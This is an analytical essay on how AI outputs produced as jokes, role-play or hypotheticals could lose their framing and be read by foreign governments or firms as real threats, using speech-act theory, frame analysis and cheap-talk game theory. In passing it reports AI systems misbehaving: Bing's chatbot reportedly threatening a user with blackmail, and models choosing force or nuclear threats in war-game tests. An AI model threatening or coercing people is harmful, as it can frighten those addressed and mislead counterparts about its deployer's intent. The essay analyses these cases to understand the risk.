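# When hypothetical or playful AI outputs are read as real threats or commitments

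## What the problem is and how it could happen

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to an instruction. People often ask one for text that isn't meant as a statement of intent, such as a joke, a few lines in character, or an answer to a hypothetical question. A government, armed force or company in a dispute with the institution that runs the model might read such text without knowing how it was produced, and mistake it for a real threat or promise by that institution.

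In an invented example, a foreign ministry is preparing for talks with a neighbouring country about a strait that both countries' ships use. An official wants to practise arguing the neighbour's side, so she tells the ministry's AI assistant to play her own minister in a bad mood, then types that the neighbour may close the strait. The assistant replies, "if you close the strait, we will sink your patrol boats". The line works for the rehearsal, but she pastes it into a message to a colleague without the instruction that produced it. He forwards it to an embassy, someone there passes it on, and the neighbour now has a threat against its navy from a genuine ministry address, although the minister never said it and nobody in the ministry decided to make it.

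### Parties and channels

The example has four parties. The model is the program that wrote the line. The deployer is the foreign ministry, which runs the system and may be seen as speaking through its output. The deployer is usually not the firm that built the model. If a ministry licenses a chatbot from Google, its neighbours still worry about threats from the ministry. The user is the official who typed the instruction. The counterpart is the neighbouring government, which reads the output and may act on it.

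The neighbour lacked the frame that the official had, meaning the shared understanding that something is a joke, a played role, a hypothetical or a serious statement. A frame mark is anything that tells a reader which of these applies. Here, the word "rehearsal" at the top of the page would have been enough.

AI output can reach a counterpart through diplomatic channels, such as notes, talks and a ministry's official accounts; military channels, such as hotlines, reports between commands and intelligence that one force gives another; or corporate channels, such as press releases, emails to suppliers and the chat window on a company's website. In the chat window, unlike the other channels, the user and the counterpart are the same person. A customer who asks a company's chatbot to pretend something has started the pretence himself, and the reply reaches him without any employee forwarding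 it, whereas in the diplomatic case the words have to pass through several people first.

### Where governments and companies use language models now

The US State Department's use is unusually well documented. Its internal chatbot, StateChat, dates from 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had spread to 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk. The department wanted it in large part for drafting. Its staff produced an average of 6,300 cables (formal written reports from posts) a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the government fund that put $18.2 million into the project. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) lists speeches, briefings, translations and even bilateral agreements among the things diplomats now draft or prepare with AI. The agreements stand out because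 their text ends up binding somebody.

Other institutions do much the same. Kirill Logvinov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the news agency TASS that, as far as Moscow knows, the UN Secretariat already uses AI to translate, summarise meetings, and draft and edit working papers (Верпета, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports on a panel where Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Foreign Office, explained that data scientists there build tools that work through "huge piles of documents" to find out where other countries stand before a negotiation.

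Rehearsal is the use closest to the invented example, and it is no longer unusual. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026), an article by a former State Department official, describes a six-hour hackathon at which ten teams of diplomats built ten working tools, including custom chatbots for negotiation training. ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a tool still in testing, uses diplomats' oral histories and the State Department's published records to help a negotiator anticipate the other side's responses. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment, told reporters in November 2026 that one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully. He added that people must always check the result (ПРАЙМ, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). The Center for Strategic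 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's position to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine (WBGO, 2025).

The armed forces have more users. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the expansion of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, beyond Google's Gemini. About 1.5 million people used the platform in June 2026 (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). By late September it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), and about half a million of its users counted as "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). These counts reveal little about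 what people do with it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, interviewed in Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield*, thinks the American military is still in a "trial phase" with chatbots and stresses how little of it outsiders can see.

Companies let chatbots answer customers, and staff use them to prepare for difficult conversations. Fortune (2025) described a business-school teacher who built a custom chatbot for negotiation practice and also encourages students with jobs or internships to bring important workplace interactions to AI tools.

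### The worry in four steps

Stated as an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. Output that nobody meant seriously reaches a counterpart.
2. It loses its frame on the way.
3. The counterpart attributes the words to the deployer and changes its estimate of what the deployer will do.
4. The counterpart acts on the new estimate.

Harm requires all four steps, and any of them may not happen. The chance of harm from any one piece of output is therefore p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each were one in ten (a made-up figure), the chance of harm would be one in ten thousand. That is small for one line of rehearsal but more worrying for a tool with tens of thousands of users. In a crisis, all four chances probably rise, because staff forward things faster and trim more from them, while the people on the other side are expecting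 threats and have less time to check. Mistakes also do more harm then.

Hypothetical AI threats are not scarce. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, cites a test in which the model LLaMA opted for force in 45 per cent of simulations, and Desmarais mentions a King's College London study in which chatbots almost always threatened nuclear use in a war game. Such text normally stays where it was made and does not reach a diplomatic counterpart. The best reason to expect this to continue is Kruchoski's observation that the diplomats' home-made tools "are not for high-stakes use".

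But the same article, in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), gives a reason for doubt. When headquarters is slow to provide tools, diplomats find commercial ones, and Kruchoski says the real security risk comes from using these on personal devices and consumer accounts. The ministry has no control over a rehearsal on a private account.

Hypothetical text can also reach outside readers without being leaked. Kruchoski describes a communications team that uses a single workflow to brainstorm campaign ideas with language models, generate the pictures, and distribute the result through established channels. The hypothetical ideas and the finished product are only a few steps apart. The Pentagon officials in Hale's report use AI to write reports to Congress, so model-written text already routinely goes to readers outside the institution. According to MeriTalk, the State Department plans to move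 towards systems in which several AI agents complete complex workflows together. If one agent explores options and another sends messages, a person may no longer review what passes between them.

**Losing the frame.** In a chat program, the frame is usually in the instruction, and anyone can copy the reply without it. The sentence about the patrol boats contains no sign of play. Including one would have made it a worse rehearsal line, since the user asked for a convincing minister.

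The Belfer Center's paper contains a good example of how this works. It tells a story in which the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, approves "a carefully worded statement" on freedom of navigation, and a Philippine ship is free by the time he lands in Berlin. The passage is written in the past tense, like a news report, and only the next paragraph says that this "story" no longer seems unrealistic. The material is hypothetical, it comes from a research centre rather than a state, and nothing in the passage attributes it to an AI model. But someone who read only the first half could reasonably believe that the events happened.

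Software can do the cutting too. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, told a congressional committee that his troops used AI "bots" to rewrite top secret intelligence at a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could have it during the Iran war (AP, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). Such a rewrite is meant to keep the substance and remove what the next reader isn't cleared to see. AP reports no case in which a bot dropped a warning that something was an exercise or a guess, but a note on where a sentence came from is the kind of detail such a rewrite might remove.

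A counterpart can accept that the words came from the ministry without changing its estimate of the ministry's intentions. It may conclude, for example, that some official was letting off steam. In *Artificial Intelligence and Diplomatic Crisis Management*, a working paper on how foreign ministries cope with uncertainty, Bjola (2022) writes that the reading of a signal depends on how clear it is, how credible the message and the messenger are, whether the channel suits it, and how well the receiver can interpret it. The patrol-boat line meets some of these tests, since it is a very clear threat and comes from a real ministry. But governments do not normally deliver ultimatums by stray forwarded email, and a competent reader would notice that.

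The reader might also notice that the line contradicts everything the minister has said in public, but still take it seriously. Bjola points out that states do not always have a clear and consistent idea of the signals they want to send, citing Germany's conflicting positions on weapons for Ukraine. A counterpart used to such inconsistency may treat a contradictory message as a sign that policy is shifting. How far it should revise its estimate depends on how often ministries that mean such a line produce it, compared with ministries that do not, and this comparison can be quantified.

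In a borderline case, the neighbour learns that the line came from a rehearsal but grows more worried anyway, because a ministry that practises a threat has presumably thought about making it. That inference may be good or bad, since the official might have rehearsed the line in order to argue against it. But it is not the mistake described here, because the neighbour understands that the line was a rehearsal.

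The counterpart government can respond by asking what the message meant, or it can wait. It can also put its navy on alert, send the patrol boats out with an escort, break off the talks or publish the message. Asking takes little effort and would usually settle things, but a government that intercepted the text may not want to reveal that it did. The response also depends on which ministry reads the message. Bjola distinguishes defence ministries, which want to win campaigns, from foreign ministries, which want to build coalitions and limit the damage a conflict does. One would expect a foreign ministry to be quicker to call and ask about the same message.

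### Forgery, factual error and deliberate ambiguity

Three other things can put an alarming sentence in front of a counterpart, and they call for different remedies.

In a forgery, someone fakes the source of a message. Leuner told the Delhi panel that the German Foreign Office already monitors influence operations that use AI to create fake websites. Authentication defends against forgery by checking that a message came from where it appears to come from. It doesn't help with the patrol-boat line, which really did come from the ministry. If anything, it makes matters worse, because a counterpart that has verified the source will trust the content more.

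A factual error is a wrong output on a serious task. For example, a translation tool might render "we will stop your patrol boats" as "we will sink your patrol boats", or a model might answer a serious question with a false report on a Chinese ship. Better models make fewer such errors, but they do not obviously produce fewer rehearsal lines that people misread, and they may write more convincing ones. Both problems can occur together if one model plays the minister and a second summarises the transcript as "the ministry's position". The first model has done its task correctly, but the second has made a factual error that hides the role-play from readers.

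A person can deliberately make a threat ambiguous by presenting it as a joke, or by having a machine say it, so that the other side feels threatened but the speaker can still claim to have been joking. A counterpart that takes such a joke seriously has understood the speaker correctly. Bjola notes that parties to a conflict sometimes send signals to confuse others about their intentions. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has said of his own AI tool, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability," as quoted in a column in The Star, *Can AI broker peace?* (2026). A ministry that accepts this will answer for its assistant's output, and will want to tell a neighbouring country that the threatening line was only a rehearsal. Even if that explanation is honest, the neighbour has reason to doubt it, because a ministry that intended a deniable threat would say the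 same thing.

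## Jokes, roleplay and hypotheticals as kinds of speech

The official who rehearsed with her ministry's assistant did not want to threaten anyone, but the assistant gave her a sentence that a real minister could have used as a threat. Philosophers of language use the term "speech act" for what a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising, ordering or warning. People can use the same sentence for different speech acts, and when they joke, play a role or pose a hypothetical, they use a sentence without performing the act it is usually used for.

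A person who tells a joke doesn't vouch that what she says is true. When Ronald Reagan joked into a microphone in 1984 that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes, he wasn't reporting a decision. A person who plays a role speaks as a character and vouches, at most, for the portrayal, such as whether her impression of an angry minister sounds like one. A person who poses a hypothetical doesn't vouch for what she supposes, but she usually does vouch that her conclusion follows from it. An adviser who says that closing the strait would start a war within a week isn't predicting a closure, but she is making a claim about its effects that her colleagues can dispute.

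### Words without the usual commitments

Some utterances perform an act instead of describing one. A person who says "I bet you sixpence" in the right circumstances has offered a bet. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin called these utterances performatives, and in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) he sorted the ways they go wrong. In a misfire, the act doesn't take place. For example, a stranger who smashes a bottle against a new ship and declares it the *Mr. Stalin* hasn't named it, because nobody appointed him to. In an abuse, the speaker is insincere but the act still takes place, so someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised. Austin rejected the excuse that the tongue swore and the heart did not, because it would also excuse bigamists and people who don't pay their bets.

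Austin accepted that a person who makes a promise "must not be joking, for example, nor writing a poem", and he wrote that an actor's words on stage are "in a peculiar way hollow or void". He called such uses parasitic on the normal use of language and set them aside. Sbisà's *How to read Austin* disputes the usual reading that Austin simply excluded them, and argues that he had reasons for not treating them in detail.

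Austin's scheme gives two separate reasons why the patrol-boat line is not a threat by the ministry: the official and her assistant were play-acting, and neither had the authority to threaten war on the ministry's behalf. The second reason holds even for a neighbour that has never heard of the rehearsal, because it can still ask whether the writer had that authority. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because making a threat takes less authority than naming a ship, and a captain with a loaded gun can make one without anyone's permission.

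In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) tried to explain how readers understand fiction. He compared a newspaper report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. The reporter makes assertions, so four rules apply to her: she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, she must be able to give evidence for it, it must not already be obvious to both her and the reader, and she commits herself to believing it. Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without intending to deceive, and a convention she shares with her readers suspends all four rules. Her words keep their ordinary meanings. Searle concluded that "there is no textual property" that identifies a text as fiction. A text is fiction because of its author's intention, and it would look like lying to someone who didn't know the convention.

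Some philosophers treat storytelling as its own kind of speech act, on a par with assertion, and *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends that view against arguments derived from Searle. Someone reading an AI's output can ignore this dispute, because on either account a novelist isn't asserting anything.

Searle's test is more useful here: an author is committed to a claim if its being false would count as a mistake. Murdoch makes no mistake if her lieutenant never existed, but Conan Doyle does if he sends Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, because the London of the stories is the real London. A rehearsal also mixes pretence with claims about the real world. The angry minister is pretend, but if the assistant mentions that the neighbour has twelve patrol boats and the official plans to rely on that, the figure is right or wrong. A counterpart who knows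 that a transcript is roleplay therefore still can't dismiss everything in it.

### How play resembles threat

In January 1952 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched two young monkeys play-fighting at a San Francisco zoo. Their moves resembled combat, yet both monkeys evidently took them as something else, so Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, inferred that they were exchanging signals that meant "this is play". A playful nip stands for a bite, but not for what a bite would stand for, such as hostility. He noticed that a threat has a similar structure, since a clenched fist refers to a punch that might come. Play and threats both point to a more violent act, which helps explain why observers confuse them.

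Bateson's human example comes from the Andaman Islands, where two sides made peace by letting each strike the other. He wrote that people could always mistake the ritual blows for real ones, and then the ceremony turned into a battle. He also described games that rest on the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of new members. A leader who "jokes" about invading a neighbour similarly leaves the neighbour unsure whether the threat is real.

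The sociologist Erving Goffman gave a general account of such changes in *Frame Analysis* (1974). Two of them are keying and fabrication, and Davis (1975) quotes his definitions of both in a review of the book. In keying, people model something on an activity that already has a meaning, and everyone involved knows that the new version is something else. Examples are a film of a robbery and the ministry's rehearsal. In fabrication, somebody arranges things so that others will have a false belief about what is going on, as in a practical joke or a con.

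According to Davis's summary, keyed frames can fail through ambiguity, error or dispute. His example of error is a person who thinks a bank robbery is under way when a crew is only filming one. The neighbour in the strait makes the same kind of error. Nobody at the ministry fabricated anything, but the neighbour can't tell, because a keyed threat looks just like a fabricated one when nothing marks it as keyed.

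### Why hypotheticals are the hardest case

Jokes are often absurd, and roleplay often names a character. Hypotheticals are usually marked by the word "if", but so are most threats. A government that threatens its neighbour normally hopes the condition is never met, so a threat, like a hypothetical, can concern events that nobody expects to happen. The table below compares three sentences about the strait.

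| Speech act | Speaker and audience | Sentence | If the neighbour closes the strait and nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A journalist to her readers | "If they close the strait, the navy will sink their patrol boats." | The journalist was wrong. |
| Warning | A friendly ambassador to the neighbour | "If you close the strait, they will sink your patrol boats." | The ambassador was wrong, though the danger may have been real. |
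| Threat | The minister to the neighbour | "If you close the strait, we will sink your patrol boats." | The minister was bluffing or changed his mind. |

The last column applies Searle's test. The journalist and the ambassador are both responsible for the evidence behind what they say. The ambassador also speaks for the listener's benefit, about a danger he doesn't control. The minister does control the danger, since he can make his sentence true or false by giving an order. He says it to change what the neighbour does.

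The three differ in wording only in their pronouns and the subject of the main clause, which are weak evidence. A planner inside the ministry who forecasts her own government's behaviour will write "we". An assistant playing the minister opposite someone playing the neighbour will also write "you". The hypothetical then has the same wording as the real threat, and even a careful reader can't distinguish them from the text alone.

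Austin gave simpler examples of the same ambiguity. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a remark about the scenery, and "I shall be there" may or may not be a promise. A speaker can usually clear up the second case by adding "I promise". But people seldom say "I hereby threaten you", so the absence of those words doesn't show whether a remark is a threat.

A counterpart that ignored everything phrased as a hypothetical would miss real threats. A minister who wants to frighten a neighbouring country without the risks of an open threat can say that if the strait closes, he fears for the safety of the patrol boats. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, calls this deliberate ambiguity "strategic deniability" and borrows the example of a driver who hints at a bribe by telling a police officer that it might be best to take care of the ticket on the spot.

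A hypothetical answer can reveal real plans even when its readers know it is hypothetical. Suppose an official asks the assistant what the ministry would do if the strait closed. The answer isn't a threat, since nobody addressed it to the neighbour. But if the assistant has access to the actual contingency plans, the answer is also a well-informed forecast, and a neighbour that obtained it would be right to take it seriously. If the assistant had no access to the plans and invented a plausible reply, the same answer would be nearly worthless as evidence. So "this was only a hypothetical" can be an honest explanation and still not tell the neighbour whether the answer reflects the ministry's real plans, which is what it most wants to know.

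### How frames get lost

A quotation repeats words without their original setting. On social media, people often quote by reposting, and Marsili points out that readers can't be sure whether a repost expresses agreement, and that there are no settled rules about what a reposter answers for. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump for retweeting invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account, he replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." The statistics were false rather than playful, and the case predates today's chatbots. But if an embassy's account reposted an AI-written threat, readers would have to guess both what kind of speech the original was and what the embassy meant by reposting it.

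Translation can change whether a statement reads as a threat or a prediction. English "will" can express either a prediction or a declared intention, and a translator may have to pick one. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a translator into English has to supply "we" or "they", and that word may be the only difference between a minister's threat and a journalist's forecast.

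Summaries are worse, because people who shorten a text tend to cut the qualifications first. Marsili notes that people who hedge persuade less and also put less of their reputation at risk. A summary that turns "we might" into "we will" therefore makes the statement stronger and puts the speaker's reputation at risk for something he never said. Summaries can also drop the words that mark a statement as part of a story or an exercise. Searle observes that one can truthfully say that Dr Watson got married, as long as one is talking about the stories. Similarly, "in the exercise, the minister threatened to sink the patrol boats" may be accurate, but without "in the exercise" it becomes a false report about a real minister.

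A screenshot can mislead because the person who takes it chooses where it begins and can leave out the instruction that prompted the output. It still looks like better evidence than a summary, since it shows the exact words.

That missing instruction is the problem most specific to AI. Searle thought that the text of a play is more like a recipe than a story, because it tells actors how to pretend. A prompt works like those directions and the reply like the performance, so someone who reads only the reply has not seen the instruction to pretend. Even the user may not see all the directions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that a chatbot typically works from a hidden text, added before the user types anything, that describes the character it is to play. If a ministry sets up a practice tool whose hidden text reads "you are a hostile negotiator",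 a complete copy of the visible chat would still leave out that instruction.

Researchers use the term context collapse for the merging of separate social circles online, which makes it hard for people to understand one another. For example, a remark that an official's colleagues would recognise as a joke can reach foreign diplomats who don't know her. Marsili adds that online text is lasting and searchable, so people can read a joke long after the occasion that made it funny. He mentions Mark Tykocinski, who resigned as president of Thomas Jefferson University after it came out that he had "liked" contentious tweets. Tykocinski, whose case did not involve AI, had thought of his likes as personal and fleeting.

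Irony in writing has a similar weakness. An ironist means something other than what they say and relies on the audience to notice, often through tone of voice. In experiments on email that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2005, listeners told sarcastic remarks from sincere ones better than readers did, but senders expected to do equally well either way. But non-verbal cues do not help people detect lies, according to a growing body of research that Marsili cites. A phone call might therefore reveal that a threat was sarcastic, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a minister who sounded serious was bluffing.

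### When the writer is a model

Austin and Searle assumed a human speaker who can either mean what they say or not mean it. It is doubtful that a language model can do either, and philosophers disagree about what should replace the speaker in these theories.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters, and that it is "role-play all the way down". Their best argument uses the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, they argue, a model produces text that fits a character without settling on a character whose intentions it has. When users provoke a polite chatbot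 into making threats, they show only that the training text included people who make threats, not that the chatbot has revealed its real self.

This explains some early episodes well. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened a user with blackmail. The chatbot generated the words, and nobody at Microsoft meant them. According to Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*, the company limited the length of conversations and tightened its filters. A firm would respond this way to a faulty product rather than to a threat it had made. The year before, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had taken the LaMDA model's statements about its own personhood as sincere, and he later said that it had asked him to hire a lawyer for it. Researchers overwhelmingly rejected his conclusion.

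The hard case is a model that can act. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a character, and that the role-play is little comfort to someone who has lost money to it. Whether models that threaten people in test scenarios would carry out their threats is a separate question. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, and say it is unclear how well it applies to fine-tuned models. The chatbots that ministries use have had a great deal of further training, and some developers now have written rules that distinguish a model's sincere statements from its performative ones.

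The role-play view also covers too much. If a chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is playing a helpful assistant, and a chatbot that threatens to sink boats is playing a minister, then "role-play" describes both, and the term doesn't help a counterpart work out which outputs it can rely on. Shanahan and colleagues suggest distinguishing some cases by generating the answer many times. Invented answers will vary widely, while answers that reflect what the model learned in training will stay much the same. But this tests for false statements, not pretended threats, and a neighbour who has only one forwarded line can't compare it with other answers.

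**Some AI outputs are assertions, and the deployer is accountable for them.** Marsili describes AI systems as "opaque" sources, meaning that nobody can hold them fully to account, and he cites several philosophers who agree that bots are not answerable as people are. But a deployer can lose friends or influence when its chatbot is wrong, and it can take on the commitments that the model can't. Suppose a consulate's chatbot tells applicants that a visa takes ten days. The consulate wants people to rely on the answer, and it can produce evidence for it and correct it. It can meet each of Searle's rules for assertion well enough, whatever goes on inside the model. If the consulate later said that the chatbot had only been playing a consular officer, Austin's reply to the man whose heart did not swear, that our word is our bond, would apply to the consulate too.

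This view works best where the deployer has clearly handed over a task, and less well when an output goes beyond that task. A ministry might, for example, let an assistant answer routine letters from embassies. One embassy asks what would happen if its country closed the strait, and the assistant replies that the navy would sink that country's patrol boats. The ministry authorised the assistant to write to embassies but not to make war policy. The reply seems to be a misfire in Austin's sense, because the assistant lacked the standing to make such a threat. Yet it came through the proper channel in answer to a serious question, and the embassy has no way to know the limits of the assistant's authority.

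**Only the deployer's intention counts.** One can reach this view by combining Searle with Shanahan and colleagues. If the author's intention decides whether a text is fiction, and the model has no intentions, then the intentions that matter must be those of the people who use it. The view gives the right answer about the rehearsal: the ministry made no threat, because nobody there meant to threaten the neighbour. It also gives the right answer if a minister has a chatbot write a threat "in character" and sends it to frighten the neighbour, since he has then made a threat despite the pretence.

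Its weakness is that it lets the deployer judge its own case. Austin held that an insincere promise is still a promise, and that even "I declare war" is insincere but not void when the speaker doesn't intend to fight. A counterpart that relied on an official statement has a fair complaint even if the deployer privately meant nothing by it. And sometimes there is no intention to find, as when one AI agent drafts a ministry's replies and another sends them unreviewed. The officials who set up the system meant it to handle correspondence, but no one chose the sentence about the patrol boats, whether as a joke, as a hypothetical or in earnest. If a neighbour asked what the ministry meant by it, the ministry could honestly answer "nothing", even though its system had sent the sentence.

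## Threats, promises and cheap talk

If the ministry assured the neighbour that it meant nothing by the patrol-boat line, the neighbour would learn little, because the ministry would lose nothing by saying so. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when they also bind nobody and the receiver cannot verify them, as is the case here.

The theory of cheap talk bears on whether a stray line from a rehearsal would change the counterpart's estimate of what the deployer will do. If words alone can't change a sensible government's estimate, then the stray line can't either, and most of the worry disappears.

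### How much words alone can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the strait dispute, the sender is the minister. He knows how much the strait matters to his government, a number θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (it would put up with a closure) and 1 (it would fight). The neighbour, which doesn't know θ, picks a number *a* for how far it will accommodate the ministry. It wants *a* to equal θ, since conceding more gives away too much and conceding less risks a needless clash. The minister wants slightly more, θ + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and the number it wanted.

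Suppose b is 0.1. A minister with θ = 0.5 wants the neighbour to choose 0.6, so he would report 0.6 if the neighbour believed exact reports. But the neighbour can work this out and subtract 0.1. The minister would then report 0.7, and so on until the neighbour can learn nothing from the reports.

Vaguer messages can survive. Let the minister say only "minor" or "vital", and let him say "minor" whenever θ is below some cut c.

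1. On hearing "minor", the neighbour knows that θ lies between 0 and c, so its best choice is the middle, c/2. On hearing "vital", its best choice is (1 + c)/2.
2. A minister whose θ is exactly c must have no preference between the two words, or ministers just to one side of the cut would switch. He wants c + b, so that number must lie halfway between the neighbour's two choices: c + b = (1 + 2c)/4.
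3. Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the neighbour chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A minister at the cut wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The two words reduce the neighbour's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031.

A third word wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and three such intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff between "minor" and "vital" falls to 0, so every minister says "vital" and the neighbour learns nothing.

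Crawford and Sobel proved that, under much more general assumptions, the sender still reveals only which interval the truth lies in when the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only its own behaviour. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, so the theorem stands.

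In the example, "vital" covers more than twice as wide a range as "minor", because a sender who wants to look tough has little reason to say that he doesn't care. The figures are upper limits on what talk can achieve. If the neighbour ignores everything the minister says, the minister has no reason to choose his words carefully, so the neighbour is right to ignore them.

### Why governments overstate their resolve

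In a crisis, each side most wants to know the other's resolve, its willingness to bear costs, including war, to get its way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that leaders know only their own side's resolve and have good reasons to misstate it.

In one model, state A can seize something from state B, and B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Before A moves, B may announce which interests it would fight for. If B gives up nothing by making the announcement, it doesn't affect how much A takes. If a certain announcement did make A take less, B would make it whether or not it would fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

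This result is bleaker than the one for the minister at b = 0.1 because the senders want different things. In that model, a minister who barely cares about the strait doesn't want the neighbour to treat him as ready for war, because the neighbour would then concede more than he wants. B, however, never thinks that A has taken too little.

Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to say this whether or not it was true, and their secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". They discounted the warning, much as the theory implies they should have, but it was true.

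Leaders sometimes also have an incentive to hide their resolve. In July 1914, the German chancellor hid how strongly he backed Austria's plans because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for anyone to back down.

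### What makes a threat credible

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) quotes, as typical of the field, the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that words are cheap, "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". Schelling's remedy was for the adversary to commit itself to carrying out what it says. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees it burn has reason to believe he will fight. Schelling also compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together. A climber who moves towards the edge risks slipping and pulling both of them down, so his willingness to move there shows how much he cares about getting his way.

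A costly signal is a message or act whose consequences would deter a sender who didn't mean it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by making a threat in public. They sink costs when they immediately spend money they can't recover whatever happens, for instance on mobilising troops.

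Suppose the minister threatens to fight over the strait but never would. He gains V if the neighbour gives way, which happens with probability p, and loses k if he has to back down. Bluffing is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)k. If threats work three times in four, k must be more than three times V to deter him, and the more readily neighbours believe threats, the larger k must be. A sunk cost deters the same bluff if it exceeds pV. But a leader who means his threat bears the sunk cost even when the threat succeeds, whereas a leader who has tied his hands loses nothing in that case. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev objects that real military moves both sink costs and tie hands, since sending a fleet costs money and recalling it is embarrassing.

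Much of the research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which these costs keep rising while the public confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so he suggested that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

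Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard disputed this in 2011, arguing that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*. The article also cites researchers who argue that some authoritarian governments face similar costs, which would weaken the contrast with democracies.

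Defenders reply that if audience costs work, leaders who would face them seldom make empty threats, so there should be few historical cases of leaders being punished for backing down. They also point to survey experiments by Michael Tomz, in which Americans thought worse of a president who threatened and backed down than of one who had stayed out. Both replies have some force against Trachtenberg, though disapproval in a survey doesn't show that a rival government would change its plans. They are weaker against Snyder and Borghard, because if leaders rarely make clear threats, audience costs rarely come into play.

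The patrol-boat line doesn't commit anyone to anything while it stays in an email, since no domestic audience has heard it. That could change if the neighbour published it. The minister would have to disown the line in front of his own voters, and some of them might see the denial as a retreat. He would then face something like an audience cost for a threat he never made, or be tempted to stand by it.

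### When plain talk still informs

Diplomacy sometimes works without a public audience or troop movements. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, delicately and in private, that it couldn't promise to stay neutral. Trager shows that the Russians believed this and from then on expected Germany to support Austria.

Trager's explanation starts from the options of the government that hears a threat. Besides giving in or refusing, it can arm, look for allies or strike first. A government that wouldn't really fight has a reason not to provoke such a reaction, so a threat is some evidence of resolve. Trager compares this to applying for a well-paid job as a pilot. The applicant has a good reason not to exaggerate her flying hours, because she may end up flying the plane. Anne Sartori proposed a different reason for believing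 private threats, which is that governments avoid getting caught in a bluff because they want others to trust them next time. Trager accepts that reputation matters but thinks it explains the German case poorly, since the reply was too noncommittal to put much reputation at risk.

In the same model, a highly resolved government may keep quiet so that its opponent won't prepare. This can lead to a war that a plain warning would have prevented.

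Game theorists still class these messages as cheap talk because any harm to the sender comes from the receiver's response, not from sending the message. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that most information sharing happens without costly signaling in the formal sense.

The neighbour makes a mistake when it applies Trager's reasoning to the patrol-boat line. If a minister had said it, the neighbour could soundly infer, "They must have known we would arm ourselves if they said this, and they said it anyway." But the official at her desk accepted no such risk, because she didn't expect the neighbour to read the line.

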